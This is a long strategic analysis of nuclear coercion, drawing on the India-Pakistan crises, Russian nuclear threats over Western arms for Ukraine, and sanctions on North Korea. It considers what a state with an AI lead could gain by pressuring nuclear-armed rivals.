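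So the weaker side is safe only if some risk of escalation remains. According to Kapur, Pakistan relies on a low risk that a raid would lead directly to nuclear use and a serious risk that a full-scale war would. Former prime minister Benazir Bhutto told him that senior army officers had believed India "could not resort to conventional war" over the Kashmir insurgency because of Pakistan's nuclear deterrent. The risk of escalation also attracts foreign mediators, whom Pakistan wants and India doesn't.

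Kapur's main opponent is Šumit Ganguly, who stresses that nuclear weapons have kept these disputes from growing into full-scale wars, according to FPRI's *India, Pakistan, and the Bomb*. Both could be right, since nuclear weapons might make crises more common but also limit how far they escalate. Kapur's objection is important for an AI leader because, if he is right, a weaker state's protection from small attacks depends on how much the stronger state fears a big war, and that fear can fade.

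### Kargil, 1999

In early 1999 Pakistani soldiers crossed the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, and occupied mountain positions near Kargil. They took a strip 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front, from which they could threaten the roads that supplied Indian troops. Pakistan said the soldiers were irregular fighters. Its leaders expected the country's new nuclear status to restrain India and to bring in outside powers worried about a nuclear war.

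India raised its force in the area from fewer than 10 infantry battalions to more than 50 and sent them uphill under artillery and machine-gun fire, mostly above 15,000 feet. Its aircraft bombed the positions but had orders to stay on the Indian side of the line. India also moved warships into the Arabian Sea and threatened to blockade Karachi. Attacking Pakistan on flatter ground, as India had done in 1965, would have been easier, but the government ruled that out, partly because it feared a nuclear response.

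The fighting killed more than 1,000 soldiers. It ended in July, when the United States brokered a Pakistani withdrawal and President Bill Clinton promised to take a "personal interest" in Kashmir. Pakistan gained little beyond that promise. It lost hundreds of men and most of its diplomatic support, and quarrels between its generals and its civilian government contributed to a coup that October. Nuclear weapons probably deterred a wider Indian attack, but they didn't help Pakistan keep the territory it had seized.

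V.P. Malik, who had commanded the Indian army, told Kapur that if Pakistan could fight at Kargil without a nuclear war, India could do something similar. A senior officer said many Indian policymakers thought Pakistan would not use its nuclear weapons "until it is half gone".

India acted on this new confidence after terrorists attacked its parliament in December 2001. In the largest mobilisation in its history, it massed about 500,000 troops on the border and demanded that Pakistan hand over 20 fugitives, close militant training camps and stop fighters crossing into Kashmir. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, banned two militant groups, and infiltration fell for a few months. In May 2002 attackers killed 32 people at an Indian army camp, and by the middle of the year infiltration was rising again. Pakistan never handed over the fugitives, and India began withdrawing its troops in October.

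### Balakot, 2019

On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama, in Kashmir. India had answered a 2016 attack with ground raids just across the Line of Control. This time its jets dropped guided bombs on what it called a militant training camp near Balakot, in undisputed Pakistani territory. India said it had killed many militants, but satellite images showed the main buildings still standing.

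Pakistan replied the next day with air strikes near Indian military sites in Kashmir and said it had aimed at open ground. It also shot down an Indian jet and captured the pilot. Indian air defenders mistakenly shot down one of their own helicopters, killing seven people. Pakistan returned the pilot on 1 March, and the crisis subsided.

Each government could claim some success to its own public. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, campaigned on national security and won a larger majority that spring, while Pakistan could point to the captured pilot and its restraint in releasing him. Neither side had changed the other's policy on Kashmir, but the strike set a precedent, and India went much further six years later.

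### May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a tourist spot in Indian-administered Kashmir. Many survivors said the gunmen had singled out Hindu men. The Resistance Front, an offshoot of the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba, claimed the attack and then retracted the claim. India blamed Pakistan, which offered a joint investigation. India refused because it had found Pakistan's cooperation worthless after the 2008 Mumbai attacks.

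India first applied pressure without using force, by suspending the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the rivers the two countries share and had survived every earlier crisis. Pakistan replied that diverting the water would be an act of war, closed its airspace to Indian aircraft and stopped all trade with India.

Shortly after midnight on 7 May, India struck nine sites that it linked to militant groups, according to Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025). It used precision-guided artillery and drones against seven sites in or near Kashmir. It used cruise missiles against the other two, Muridke and Bahawalpur, in Pakistani Punjab, which it had not attacked so deeply since 1971. NBR's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* points out that Punjab is the heartland of Pakistan's army. By choosing targets there, India signalled that distance no longer gave protection.

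India also limited the attack by avoiding military targets and keeping its aircraft on its own side of the border. By its own account, it told Pakistan over a military hotline that it would stop there if Pakistan did. This restraint may have contributed to India's losses, because Pakistan's air defences were intact when its forces attacked the Indian jets and probably shot down several.

The fighting then escalated in steps. Pakistan sent waves of drones into India on the nights of 7 and 8 May, and India used Israeli-made drones against Pakistani air-defence radars, including one in Lahore. Pakistan publicly denied its drone attacks, so India's response looked like fresh aggression to many Pakistanis. On the night of 9 May, Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India for the first time. Indian defences apparently intercepted one near Sirsa, about 130 kilometres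 from the border. India struck at least 11 sites that night, most of them air bases.

The May 2025 conflict killed fewer than 200 people on both sides, more than 50 of them through shelling and gunfire near the Line of Control. Kargil killed far more. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) ranks the 2025 conflict as the most serious since 1971 only in terms of how far the strikes reached and what they hit.

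The two governments still disagree about much of what happened.

| Question | India | Pakistan | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was behind Pahalgam? | Militants backed by Pakistan | India staged it or exploited it | Most governments accepted India's view, though India released little proof |
| Who died in the strikes on 7 May? | More than 100 terrorists | 40 civilians | Pakistan expected an attack and had been emptying likely targets |
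| How many jets did India lose that day? | Gave no number; said all pilots came home | Shot down six | Evidence supports up to four |
| Did Pakistan send drones before the last night? | Yes, several hundred | No | Videos and witnesses show Indian defences firing on both nights |
| What did the last night's strikes damage? | 11 Pakistani sites; limited damage at four of its own | Major damage at 15 Indian air bases | Satellite images confirm most of the Indian strikes on air bases, and no clear damage in India |
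| Who arranged the ceasefire? | The two armies, directly | The United States helped | American calls came before the deal on the hotline |

### How close it came to the nuclear threshold

American officials became alarmed before the heaviest strikes. On 8 May Vice President JD Vance called the conflict "fundamentally none of our business", but the next day he phoned Modi to warn of a dramatic escalation. McClafferty cites a later press report that American intelligence agencies believed India had launched a BrahMos, a fast cruise missile, at Pakistan. Clary, writing earlier, suggested that the United States might have seen Pakistan preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. Neither explanation for the alarm has been publicly confirmed.

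<!-- -->

A few hours later India hit Nur Khan, an air base near Islamabad. BusinessWorld reported that the base is just over a mile from the headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". Clary found no sign that India was aiming at the nuclear headquarters, but he couldn't tell whether Pakistan understood that. Indian media reported intercepted messages in which Pakistanis worried that their command systems would be next. There is almost no evidence for a rumour that India also bombed a nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills, and the Indian air force denied it.

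That morning Pakistan's military told Reuters that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. About three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Two analysts at the Modern War Institute, part of the US military academy at West Point, wrote soon afterwards that neither country had felt the need to signal a willingness to use nuclear weapons. That seems too reassuring, because the announcement was a nuclear signal, though it committed Pakistan to little and could be quickly withdrawn. Its main audience may have been Washington.

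At around the same time, the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke by phone with Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, and apparently got Pakistan to agree to seek a ceasefire. A Pakistani general called his Indian counterpart on the hotline at 9:15 am Indian time and got no answer. They spoke in the early afternoon and agreed at 3:30 pm to stop fighting. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire before either government did.

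Clary attributes the end of the fighting to a mixture of Indian military pressure, American persuasion and Pakistan's sense that it had hit back. Pakistan probably didn't yet know how little damage it had done. India could have continued, but apparently decided that further strikes weren't worth the losses and danger.

### Whether the strikes changed Pakistani policy

Modi described the operation as a "new normal" and said India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail". Pakistan replied that its counterstrikes had denied India the freedom to conduct such operations. McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials and found that each side thought it had kept escalation under control. One interviewee called this mismatch "one of the most alarming elements" of the crisis, because it encourages each side to take more risks next time.

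India is right that it has been able to punish Pakistan in short, limited ways without provoking nuclear use. It went from ground raids in 2016 to a single air strike in 2019 and then to missile strikes on major air bases. But in that last conflict India seized no territory, sent no aircraft across the border and stopped after four days. These episodes don't show that India could safely fight the larger war that Kapur thinks nuclear weapons deter. Pakistan was also able to shoot down Indian jets and fire ballistic missiles without provoking nuclear use.

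It is much less clear that the punishment worked. In a discussion published by The Wire a year later, the Indian commentator Sushant Singh said India had aimed to dismantle the terrorist infrastructure and deter further attacks. If Pakistan had cleared the buildings before India hit them, the strikes did little to achieve the first aim. On deterrence, the Indian Takshashila Institution's *An Honest Anniversary* (2026) concludes that Pakistan's strategic behaviour is "unchanged" and that it still supports cross-border terrorism. In September 2026 India's former defence chief, Anil Chauhan, still described Pakistan's use of proxy fighters as a major concern (Rana, *Pak pacts may fuel ‘overconfidence’*, 2026). Later that month India's defence minister again threatened Pakistan, this time with "every kind of strike" (Hindustan Times, *India ready for ‘every kind of strike’ against terrorism*,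 2026).

These are Indian judgements about a policy that Pakistan denies having, and the Takshashila Institution wants military reforms that a failure would help to justify. Nobody can count the attacks Pakistan might have supported but didn't. In *From Symbolism to Strategy*, Pant (2026) is more favourable and sees a lasting move "from calibrated caution to calibrated coercion", but that is a change in India's behaviour, not Pakistan's. A fall in attacks over several years would be better evidence, since the lull of 2002 lasted only months.

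Pakistan created a single chief over all its armed forces and put its conventional missiles and armed drones under a new rocket command, separate from the nuclear forces. These changes should let it answer the next Indian strike faster without using nuclear weapons. The separation might also make it easier to tell a conventional response from a nuclear one, although the missiles will look much the same in flight.

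Munir, the general who commanded Pakistan's forces, benefited from the conflict. He became a field marshal and was a guest at the White House, and in 2026 he helped broker a ceasefire between the United States and Iran. The Takshashila Institution counts three occasions in about six weeks when Trump backed down over Iran and cited Pakistani requests. Some Indian commentators think Trump was using Pakistan as an excuse for decisions he wanted to make anyway. Even so, a year after India set out to punish Pakistan, Munir had better access to Washington than India did.

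India has also made its own restraint harder to maintain. RUSI's *Calibrated Force* notes that India no longer tries to tie an attack to agents of the Pakistani state, and treats Pakistan's failure to control militants as reason enough to strike. A small group that wanted a war could now try to start one by killing tourists, even if Pakistan's generals did not want one.

Pakistan's refusal to change course is weak evidence of how it would respond to severe pressure, because the pressure was mild. The air bases suffered damage but kept working, and repairs to one runway were visible the next day. An AI leader with better drones and missile defences could do far more harm with fewer losses of its own. But in 2002 Khalid Kidwai listed the destruction of a large part of Pakistan's land or air forces as one of the thresholds for using nuclear weapons, so more effective strikes would come closer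 to that threshold.

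## Russian nuclear threats and Western arms for Ukraine

India struck Pakistan for four days in May 2025. Western governments have kept up much heavier pressure on Russia since it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, by arming Ukraine while keeping their own armies out of the fighting. By late 2024 they were letting Ukraine fire long-range Western missiles into Russia. Russian officials responded to most increases in this support with warnings, many of them nuclear. An AI leader that increased pressure on a rival in stages would probably face similar warnings.

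### The threat that leaves something to chance

A threat of all-out nuclear war over a shipment of tanks is as hard to believe as one over a border raid. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a more believable kind of threat, which he called a threat that leaves something to chance. A government takes steps that make an accidental nuclear war more likely, such as putting missile crews on alert or fighting close to another nuclear power's troops. The war could then start through a false alarm, a misread order or an officer who acts alone.

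Both sides share the danger, so the side willing to run the higher risk wins. Strategists call this a *competition in risk-taking*, and it suits states that are weaker in other ways.

The political scientist Robert Powell turned Schelling's idea into a model. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) compares a crisis to an auction in which the bidders offer risk instead of money. Each side decides how high it will let the risk climb before it quits. The side willing to accept more risk wins, unless disaster strikes first, and both sides are exposed to the rising risk until the other side gives in.

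Suppose that winning is worth *w* to a state, that backing down costs it *s*, and that a nuclear disaster costs it *d*. If it runs a risk *r* of disaster and otherwise wins, it can expect *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*. If it backs down, it gets −*s*. Holding on is therefore worthwhile as long as

*r* ≤ (*w* + *s*) / (*w* + *d*).

Powell defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of disaster it will run. This limit equals the state's stake in the dispute divided by its loss from disaster. The stake is how much better winning is for the state than backing down, and the loss is how much better winning is than disaster.

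If a target's stake is 20% of what it would lose in a disaster, it will tolerate up to a 20% risk of disaster, while a leader whose stake is 2% of its loss will tolerate only 2%. If the target raises the risk to any level between the two, such as 5%, the leader should give up and the target should hold on. Having ten times the target's economy or far better AI helps the leader only if it changes one of these quantities.

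If both sides knew these limits, the leader would see that it was going to lose and wouldn't start a crisis. In Powell's account, crises happen when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. The same uncertainty also makes states cautious. In one of his examples, a state that would accept a 10% risk for a certain win ends up running a risk of about 1.5%, because running more risk only somewhat raises the chance that the other side will quit.

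### What an AI lead could change

Better missile defences would reduce the leader's loss from disaster, but in the example above, halving that loss would raise the leader's limit only from 2% to 4%. To match the target's 20%, the leader would have to cut its loss by nine tenths. Powell likewise concluded that missile defences would give the United States only modest extra freedom against a small nuclear state unless they were very good. He also thought they could make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis.

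An AI lead has less obvious effects on the stakes. It might even raise the target's stake, if the target fears that one concession will leave it weaker in the next dispute. The leader can lower the target's stake by pursuing its objective in slices, but each slice is usually worth less to the leader too. If the leader asks for a tenth of what it wants and both stakes shrink in proportion, the target will tolerate a 2% risk and the leader 0.2%, so the target still wins. Slicing helps when the target can't create a risk small enough to be worth taking over one slice. If its mildest nuclear alert carries a 5% risk, it won't order one over a slice for which it would accept only 2%.

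The AI lead may matter most for its effect on how much risk comes with a given amount of pressure. Military strength plays almost no part in the auction model, so Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, revised the model to give it a larger role. In the revised model, using more force makes the challenger more powerful but also raises the risk of escalation. As a result, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. On this view, a nuclear threat can succeed by making the stronger state hold back some of its strength, even if that state does not back down.

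According to *Threading the Needle* (2025), a challenger might manage the trade-off by limiting where it fights, what it hits, how large a force it uses and how long the operation lasts, but it still has to win. It also needs a strong second-strike force, so that the target state has reason to fear using even a small nuclear weapon. Because the limits make winning harder, the article predicts that successful coercion of this kind will be rare. An AI leader with better intelligence and more accurate weapons might find it easier to win within them.

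Speed could help as well. In Schram (2025), *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, the nuclear risk of a conventional war builds up over time, and evenly matched wars last longest. The chance that a war ends in a nuclear exchange is

*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*p*(1 − *p*))),

where *p* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, *n* is the rate at which the fighting could turn nuclear by accident, and *α* sets how fast conventional fighting settles the matter. If *n* is 0.1 and *α* is 1, an even match carries a 2.4% risk of a nuclear exchange, but a war in which one side has a 90% chance of winning carries only 0.9%. An AI leader that could win quickly might therefore run less risk than one that applied pressure slowly. Schram assumes, though, that neither side cares enough about the dispute to start a nuclear war deliberately. A state facing a sudden, crushing defeat may not fit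 that assumption.

Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, doubt that Western aid to Ukraine is a contest of nerves. Western governments send arms because the arms help Ukraine keep fighting, so most of this aid is denial. They accept the nuclear risk as a side effect and don't expect it to scare Russia into withdrawing.

A state that fears war more may still take the bigger risk, which makes it harder to judge resolve from behaviour. In one of Kenkel and Schram's examples, a state can answer a challenge with a mild measure that carries a 5% risk of war and secures 40% of what is in dispute, or a strong one that carries a 20% risk and secures 75%. If everything in dispute is worth 1, the mild measure costs a state that fears war less 0.1 and the strong one costs it 0.4. For a state that fears war more, the costs are 0.45 and 0.5. The first state does better with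 the mild measure and the second with the strong one, so the more fearful state runs the higher risk of war. Inexpensive, effective tools can therefore change what an AI leader does even if its willingness to risk war stays the same.

### Seven steps and the warnings that met them

On the first day of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned outsiders that if they interfered, they would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on what he called a special regime of combat duty. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops or enforcing a no-fly zone. In March 2022 the Pentagon rejected a Polish plan to send Soviet-made fighter jets to Ukraine through an American air base in Germany, partly because Russia might see it as an escalation.

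Dmitry Medvedev, who appears in the table, is a former Russian president and the deputy chairman of the country's Security Council.

| Western step | Date | Russian warning | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket artillery, with rockets that reach about 80 km | June 2022 | Putin: Russia would hit new targets if longer-range missiles followed | Carried on with conventional strikes |
| British, German and American tanks | Promised in January 2023 | Medvedev: a nuclear power's defeat in a conventional war could trigger a nuclear war | In March, announced nuclear weapons for Belarus, citing British tank ammunition |
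| British Storm Shadow cruise missiles, range over 250 km | May 2023 | Kremlin: the Russian military would respond | Carried on with conventional strikes |
| American ATACMS ballistic missiles | October 2023; longer-range version in spring 2024 | Putin: another American mistake | Carried on with conventional strikes |
| F-16 fighter aircraft | Promised in 2023, arrived in summer 2024 | Foreign minister Sergei Lavrov: Russia would treat them as a nuclear threat | Carried on with conventional strikes |
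| Permission to fire American weapons at Russian territory near Kharkiv | May 2024 | Putin: "serious consequences", especially for small, crowded European countries | Rehearsed the use of tactical nuclear weapons that month |
| Permission to fire ATACMS deeper into Russia | November 2024 | Putin: this would put NATO countries at war with Russia | Loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new missile at Dnipro |

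Ukraine eventually got most of what it asked for, but often late. It wanted ATACMS missiles in 2022 and waited more than a year for the shorter-range version. Germany's chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused throughout his time in office to send Taurus cruise missiles. Russian threats weren't the only cause of these delays. Western armies had small stocks of some weapons, Ukrainian crews needed months of training, and allies often waited for one another.

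### Autumn 2022

The most serious nuclear scare came when Russia was losing. In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through in the Kharkiv region and retook thousands of square kilometres. Putin called up 300,000 reservists, threatened to use every means available to defend Russia, and said he wasn't bluffing. On 30 September he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia, although his army fully controlled only Luhansk, and even there the front was moving.

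Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, publicly warned of catastrophic consequences if Russia used a nuclear weapon. On 6 October Biden said the risk of nuclear "Armageddon" was the highest since the Cuban missile crisis. Later that month the Russian defence minister phoned several NATO counterparts to claim that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive packed with radioactive material. Western officials feared that Russia would use this claim as an excuse for a nuclear strike. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence agencies had put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 50% if Ukraine surrounded the 30,000 Russian troops in Kherson, the only regional capital Russia had captured since the invasion.

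That estimate was for the use of a tactical weapon in Ukraine, which would not necessarily have led to an attack on American cities. Even so, a 50% chance of tactical use is alarming for a government that will accept at most a 2% chance of an attack on its cities. The risk would stay within that limit only if the chance of a tactical strike leading to such an attack were 4% or less.

In November 2022 Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson across the Dnipro River. *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 26, 2025*, from the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, links the retreat to months of Ukrainian attacks on Russian supply lines. Russia had declared the city its own six weeks earlier, but it didn't use nuclear weapons to keep it.

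This is probably the best evidence that Russia threatened more than it intended to do. But American agencies had feared the encirclement of a whole Russian force, which didn't happen because the troops escaped. Warnings from Washington, Beijing and Delhi may also have helped restrain Russia. William Burns, then CIA director, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of nuclear use that autumn, but that the West shouldn't let Russian threats intimidate it unnecessarily.

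### Kursk and the missiles of November 2024

On 6 August 2024 Ukraine sent troops into Russia's Kursk region without telling its partners in advance. Within a week it claimed to hold about 1,000 square kilometres. Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, said the operation had shown Russia's red lines to be an illusion. Russia responded with conventional forces, later joined by North Korean troops, and retook nearly all of the area by spring 2025.

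Kursk matters because it is undisputed Russian territory. But the 1,000 square kilometres Ukraine held there is less than a hundredth of one per cent of Russia, and Ukraine never looked likely to march on Moscow. Russia's doctrine at the time allowed nuclear use in a conventional war only if the state's existence was threatened. The episode suggests that a nuclear power can lose some home territory for months without using nuclear weapons, but it is a poor guide to what Russia would do if it were losing a major city.

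The missile decision three months later led to a more elaborate Russian response. On 19 November, two days after reports that Biden had given permission, Ukraine fired ATACMS at an arms depot in the Bryansk region, and Putin approved the looser nuclear doctrine the same day. On 21 November Russia struck the city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this strike. Moscow notified Washington shortly before the launch.

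That notification doesn't fit well with Schelling's idea. A government trying to raise the shared risk of an accident would have left American radar operators to guess what was coming. Russia displayed a nuclear-capable missile but took care to reduce the chance of a mistake, which suggests that Putin was also unwilling to run much risk over this step.

### Since 2025

The threats continued after Donald Trump returned to the White House and Washington began to press for a settlement. In *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 20, 2025*, ISW argued that the Kremlin was combining nuclear threats with economic offers to win American concessions without making any of its own to end the war.

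In August 2026, sources close to the Kremlin told Bloomberg that Russia was preparing heavier strikes because peace talks had reached a dead end. A growing number of Russian officials thought this could eventually mean using a tactical nuclear weapon, according to Meduza's *Kremlin sources tell Bloomberg that Putin is preparing to escalate the war* (2026). Pandey's *Russian President Vladimir Putin Could Use Tactical Nuclear Weapons In Ukraine* describes nuclear use as a last resort, says Russia is considering stronger conventional strikes first, and notes that China and India have warned against nuclear use.

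That same week Russia threatened to hit British military targets inside and outside Ukraine if Kyiv used British cruise missiles deep inside Russia, as Karmi (2026) reports in *Russia threatens strikes on UK military targets*. Ukraine had already fired Storm Shadows into Russia's Kursk region in November 2024, so Moscow was shifting an old red line to strikes deeper inside the country. The Kremlin's spokesman called reports that Russia planned to attack NATO "scare-story material", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Russia threatens UK military targets while Kremlin denies intent to attack NATO*.

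On 23 November 2026 Medvedev published an article in a Russian law journal saying that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in which Russia considers a nuclear strike. The week before, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping had signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). *The Kremlin Uses Nuclear Rhetoric to Make the West Stop Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of ISW's analysis, reports that Medvedev also wrote that Russia had not yet seen a "direct necessity" for nuclear weapons. If he is right that Ukraine has already met Russia's published conditions, an adversary can learn from them when Russia allows itself to use nuclear weapons, but very little about when it would.

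### Bluffs, or a brake on Western aid?

Zelensky believes the red lines were bluffs. Western governments crossed them one at a time, and none of the seven steps led to a nuclear strike or an open Russian attack on a NATO country. Brookings' *Why Putin is again rattling the nuclear saber* (2026) similarly argues that Putin doesn't want a nuclear war and raises the threat to bully and coerce. On this reading, gradual pressure worked. In late 2025, ISW estimated that Ukraine had liberated more than half of the territory Russia had seized since 2022. Ukraine had also taken the war into Russia.

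Western arms denied Russia a quick victory and much of the land it wanted, but Russia was still fighting in late 2026. The arms have been much more effective at denying Russia gains than at compelling it to stop, so they offer little encouragement to an AI leader that wants a rival to change its policy.

The opposing view is that the threats succeeded, even though Russia carried none of them out. Park (2026), in *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, argues that Russia counted on its arsenal to stop Western powers from intervening directly. In Park's account, fear of a wider war then limited what Ukraine's backers would do, which allowed a long and brutal conventional war to continue. NATO members had far more air power than Russia but used none of it against Russian forces in Ukraine. Delays in sending Western arms also gave Russian troops time, in the winter of 2022–23, to dig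 trenches and lay the minefields that helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive the next summer.

This fits Powell's later model fairly well, since the stronger side held back much of its strength when the weaker side probably cared more about the outcome. Under Schram's model, however, if each cautious delivery kept the two armies evenly matched, caution may have lowered the risk of each step but raised the total risk by lengthening the war.

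Both readings can be partly right, since Russia may have been bluffing about tanks and serious about NATO troops. The main disagreement is over whether the West could safely have moved faster, and the absence of nuclear use is weak evidence on that question. If each of the seven steps had carried an independent 1% risk of nuclear use, the chance of no nuclear use would still have been 93%, and with a 5% risk per step it would have been 70%. Western leaders also chose steps they thought Russia would tolerate, so the record doesn't include the ones they feared most.

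Russian records from October 2022 would help more, because they could show whether Putin asked for nuclear options, whether anyone moved warheads out of storage, and what he thought would happen if Kherson's garrison couldn't escape. American officials said at the time that they saw no sign Russia was preparing to use nuclear weapons. That suggests Putin was bluffing, although he could have considered using them before ordering any preparations.

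Western records could show how much of the delay in arming Ukraine came from fear of escalation. If fear was the main cause, the longest-range weapons should have arrived last regardless of stocks, whereas shortages should have delayed the scarcest weapons most. Shortages don't easily explain one known decision. In December 2022, the press reported that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS launchers it sent Ukraine so that they couldn't fire long-range missiles. Ukraine had no such missiles, so the change didn't conserve any, but it guarded against Ukraine getting them elsewhere and firing them at Russia.

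It is harder to test whether Russia's nuclear arsenal kept NATO forces out of the war. NATO bombed Serbia in 1999 and Libya in 2011, and neither country had nuclear weapons. But both also had much weaker armies than Russia, and NATO had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine, so it might have stayed out even if Russia had no nuclear weapons. The most useful Western records would show military planners recommending direct intervention and political leaders rejecting it specifically because of Russia's nuclear weapons.

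## Sanctions on North Korea and Russia

Western governments armed Ukraine and also tried to make the war too expensive for Russia to continue. They froze the Russian central bank's reserves, stopped buying most of Russia's energy and banned sales to its arms industry. Years earlier, the UN Security Council had cut North Korea off from most legal trade because of its nuclear weapons programme. Both countries lost a great deal of money, but North Korea kept its weapons and built more, and Russia was still fighting in December 2026.

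### How sanctions are meant to work

*International Economic Sanctions* defines sanctions as the withdrawal of normal trade and financial relations in order to punish another country. The usual aim is to make a policy cost the target more than it is worth. The target has a reason to comply only if it expects the sender to lift the sanctions afterwards. If sanctions cost the target 4% of its income a year, and it thinks there is a 50% chance that they will stay even if it complies, complying saves it only 2% a year on average.

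Sanctions can also work by denying the target goods it needs, as when a ban on aircraft alloys makes drones harder to build. Sometimes the main aim is to send a signal. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of American sanctions on China after the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. It also cites a study which found that sanctioning one party to a military conflict modestly deterred that state, and others like it, from starting new conflicts over the next five years.

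What the sanctioning country demands matters because it determines how much the target would lose by complying. A government loses little by releasing a political prisoner, but giving up territory, or weapons that it thinks keep it in power, may harm it more than any embargo would.

### How often sanctions succeed

Hufbauer and colleagues examined 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each episode two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied them. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so an episode needed at least 3 for both. If the sender got everything it wanted but sanctions played only a minor part, the product was 4 × 2 = 8, which counted as a failure.

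| What the sender wanted | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A modest policy change, such as a prisoner's release | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| A new regime or a move to democracy | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| An end to a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| A weaker military, including in major wars | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Another major change, such as giving up territory | 10 | 33 | 30% |
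| All goals | 70 | 204 | 34% |

There are more attempts than episodes because some episodes had several phases, targets or goals. A success can be fairly small, since a score of 9 means only that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal the sender partly achieved.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even this count was far too generous. An earlier edition had listed 40 successes in 115 cases, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Sanctions Dud*. Pape reviewed the 40 and accepted five. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in another eight the target had never made the concession.

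An opposite bias makes sanctions look less effective. A government that expects to give in has good reason to do so when it first hears the threat, so senders end up imposing sanctions disproportionately on targets that have already decided to resist. The 174 episodes include some threats, but private threats leave little record.

The dispute is more about how often sanctions succeed overall than about which goals they achieve most often, and an AI leader would most want to know the latter. Sanctions succeed less often when the demand is major than when it is modest, and least often when the goal is to end a military adventure. Updated figures in Cato Unbound, an online magazine, show no successes in ten attempts to end one between 1970 and 2014.

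Sanctions also succeeded more often against friends (46%) than against adversaries (19%). In seven of the nine successes against adversaries, the sender also used or threatened military force. A state that sanctions a nuclear-armed adversary will usually have to do so without using or threatening force.

### North Korea since 2006

The Security Council first sanctioned North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, mostly restricting trade in weapons and luxury goods. In 2016 and 2017, after more nuclear tests and the first flights of missiles that could probably reach the United States, the council imposed much harsher sanctions, with China and Russia voting in favor. It banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, told other countries to send North Korean workers home, and limited North Korea's imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year.

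South Korea's trade agency estimated that North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. Kim Jong Un clearly wanted sanctions relief. In 2018 he stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, and in Hanoi in February 2019 he offered to dismantle his main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, if the United States would support lifting the most damaging sanctions. Donald Trump refused because the deal would have left North Korea with its existing weapons and other nuclear sites.

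That offer is the best evidence that the sanctions gave Washington something to bargain with. Kim may also have been reacting to Trump's threats of war in 2017, or he may have paused testing because his engineers had already learned what they needed. He resumed long-range missile tests in 2022.

North Korea also evaded the sanctions. Ships carrying its coal switched off their tracking signals, and foreign tankers transferred oil to its ships at sea. The UN's panel of experts reported that it exported coal worth about $370 million in the first eight months of 2019, more than all its recorded exports in 2018. Stolen cryptocurrency has probably brought in more. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly six times its recorded exports in 2018.

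China accounts for more than 90% of North Korea's recorded trade and has never wanted sanctions harsh enough to bring down the North Korean regime. Russia went further and stopped supporting the sanctions it had voted for. After invading Ukraine, it needed artillery shells, which North Korea had in large numbers, and it later took North Korean troops. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, have set up a replacement monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate.

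SIPRI, a Swedish institute that tracks nuclear arsenals, estimated that North Korea had 10 to 20 warheads at the start of 2017 and about 50 at the start of 2025. The sanctions may have slowed this growth, but nobody can say how many warheads North Korea would have built with free access to foreign money and parts.

### What a thousandfold advantage buys

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea but little ability to coerce it on issues it cares about. The ratio is about right, since their combined output is roughly $32 trillion a year and South Korea's central bank estimates North Korea's at a little over $30 billion.

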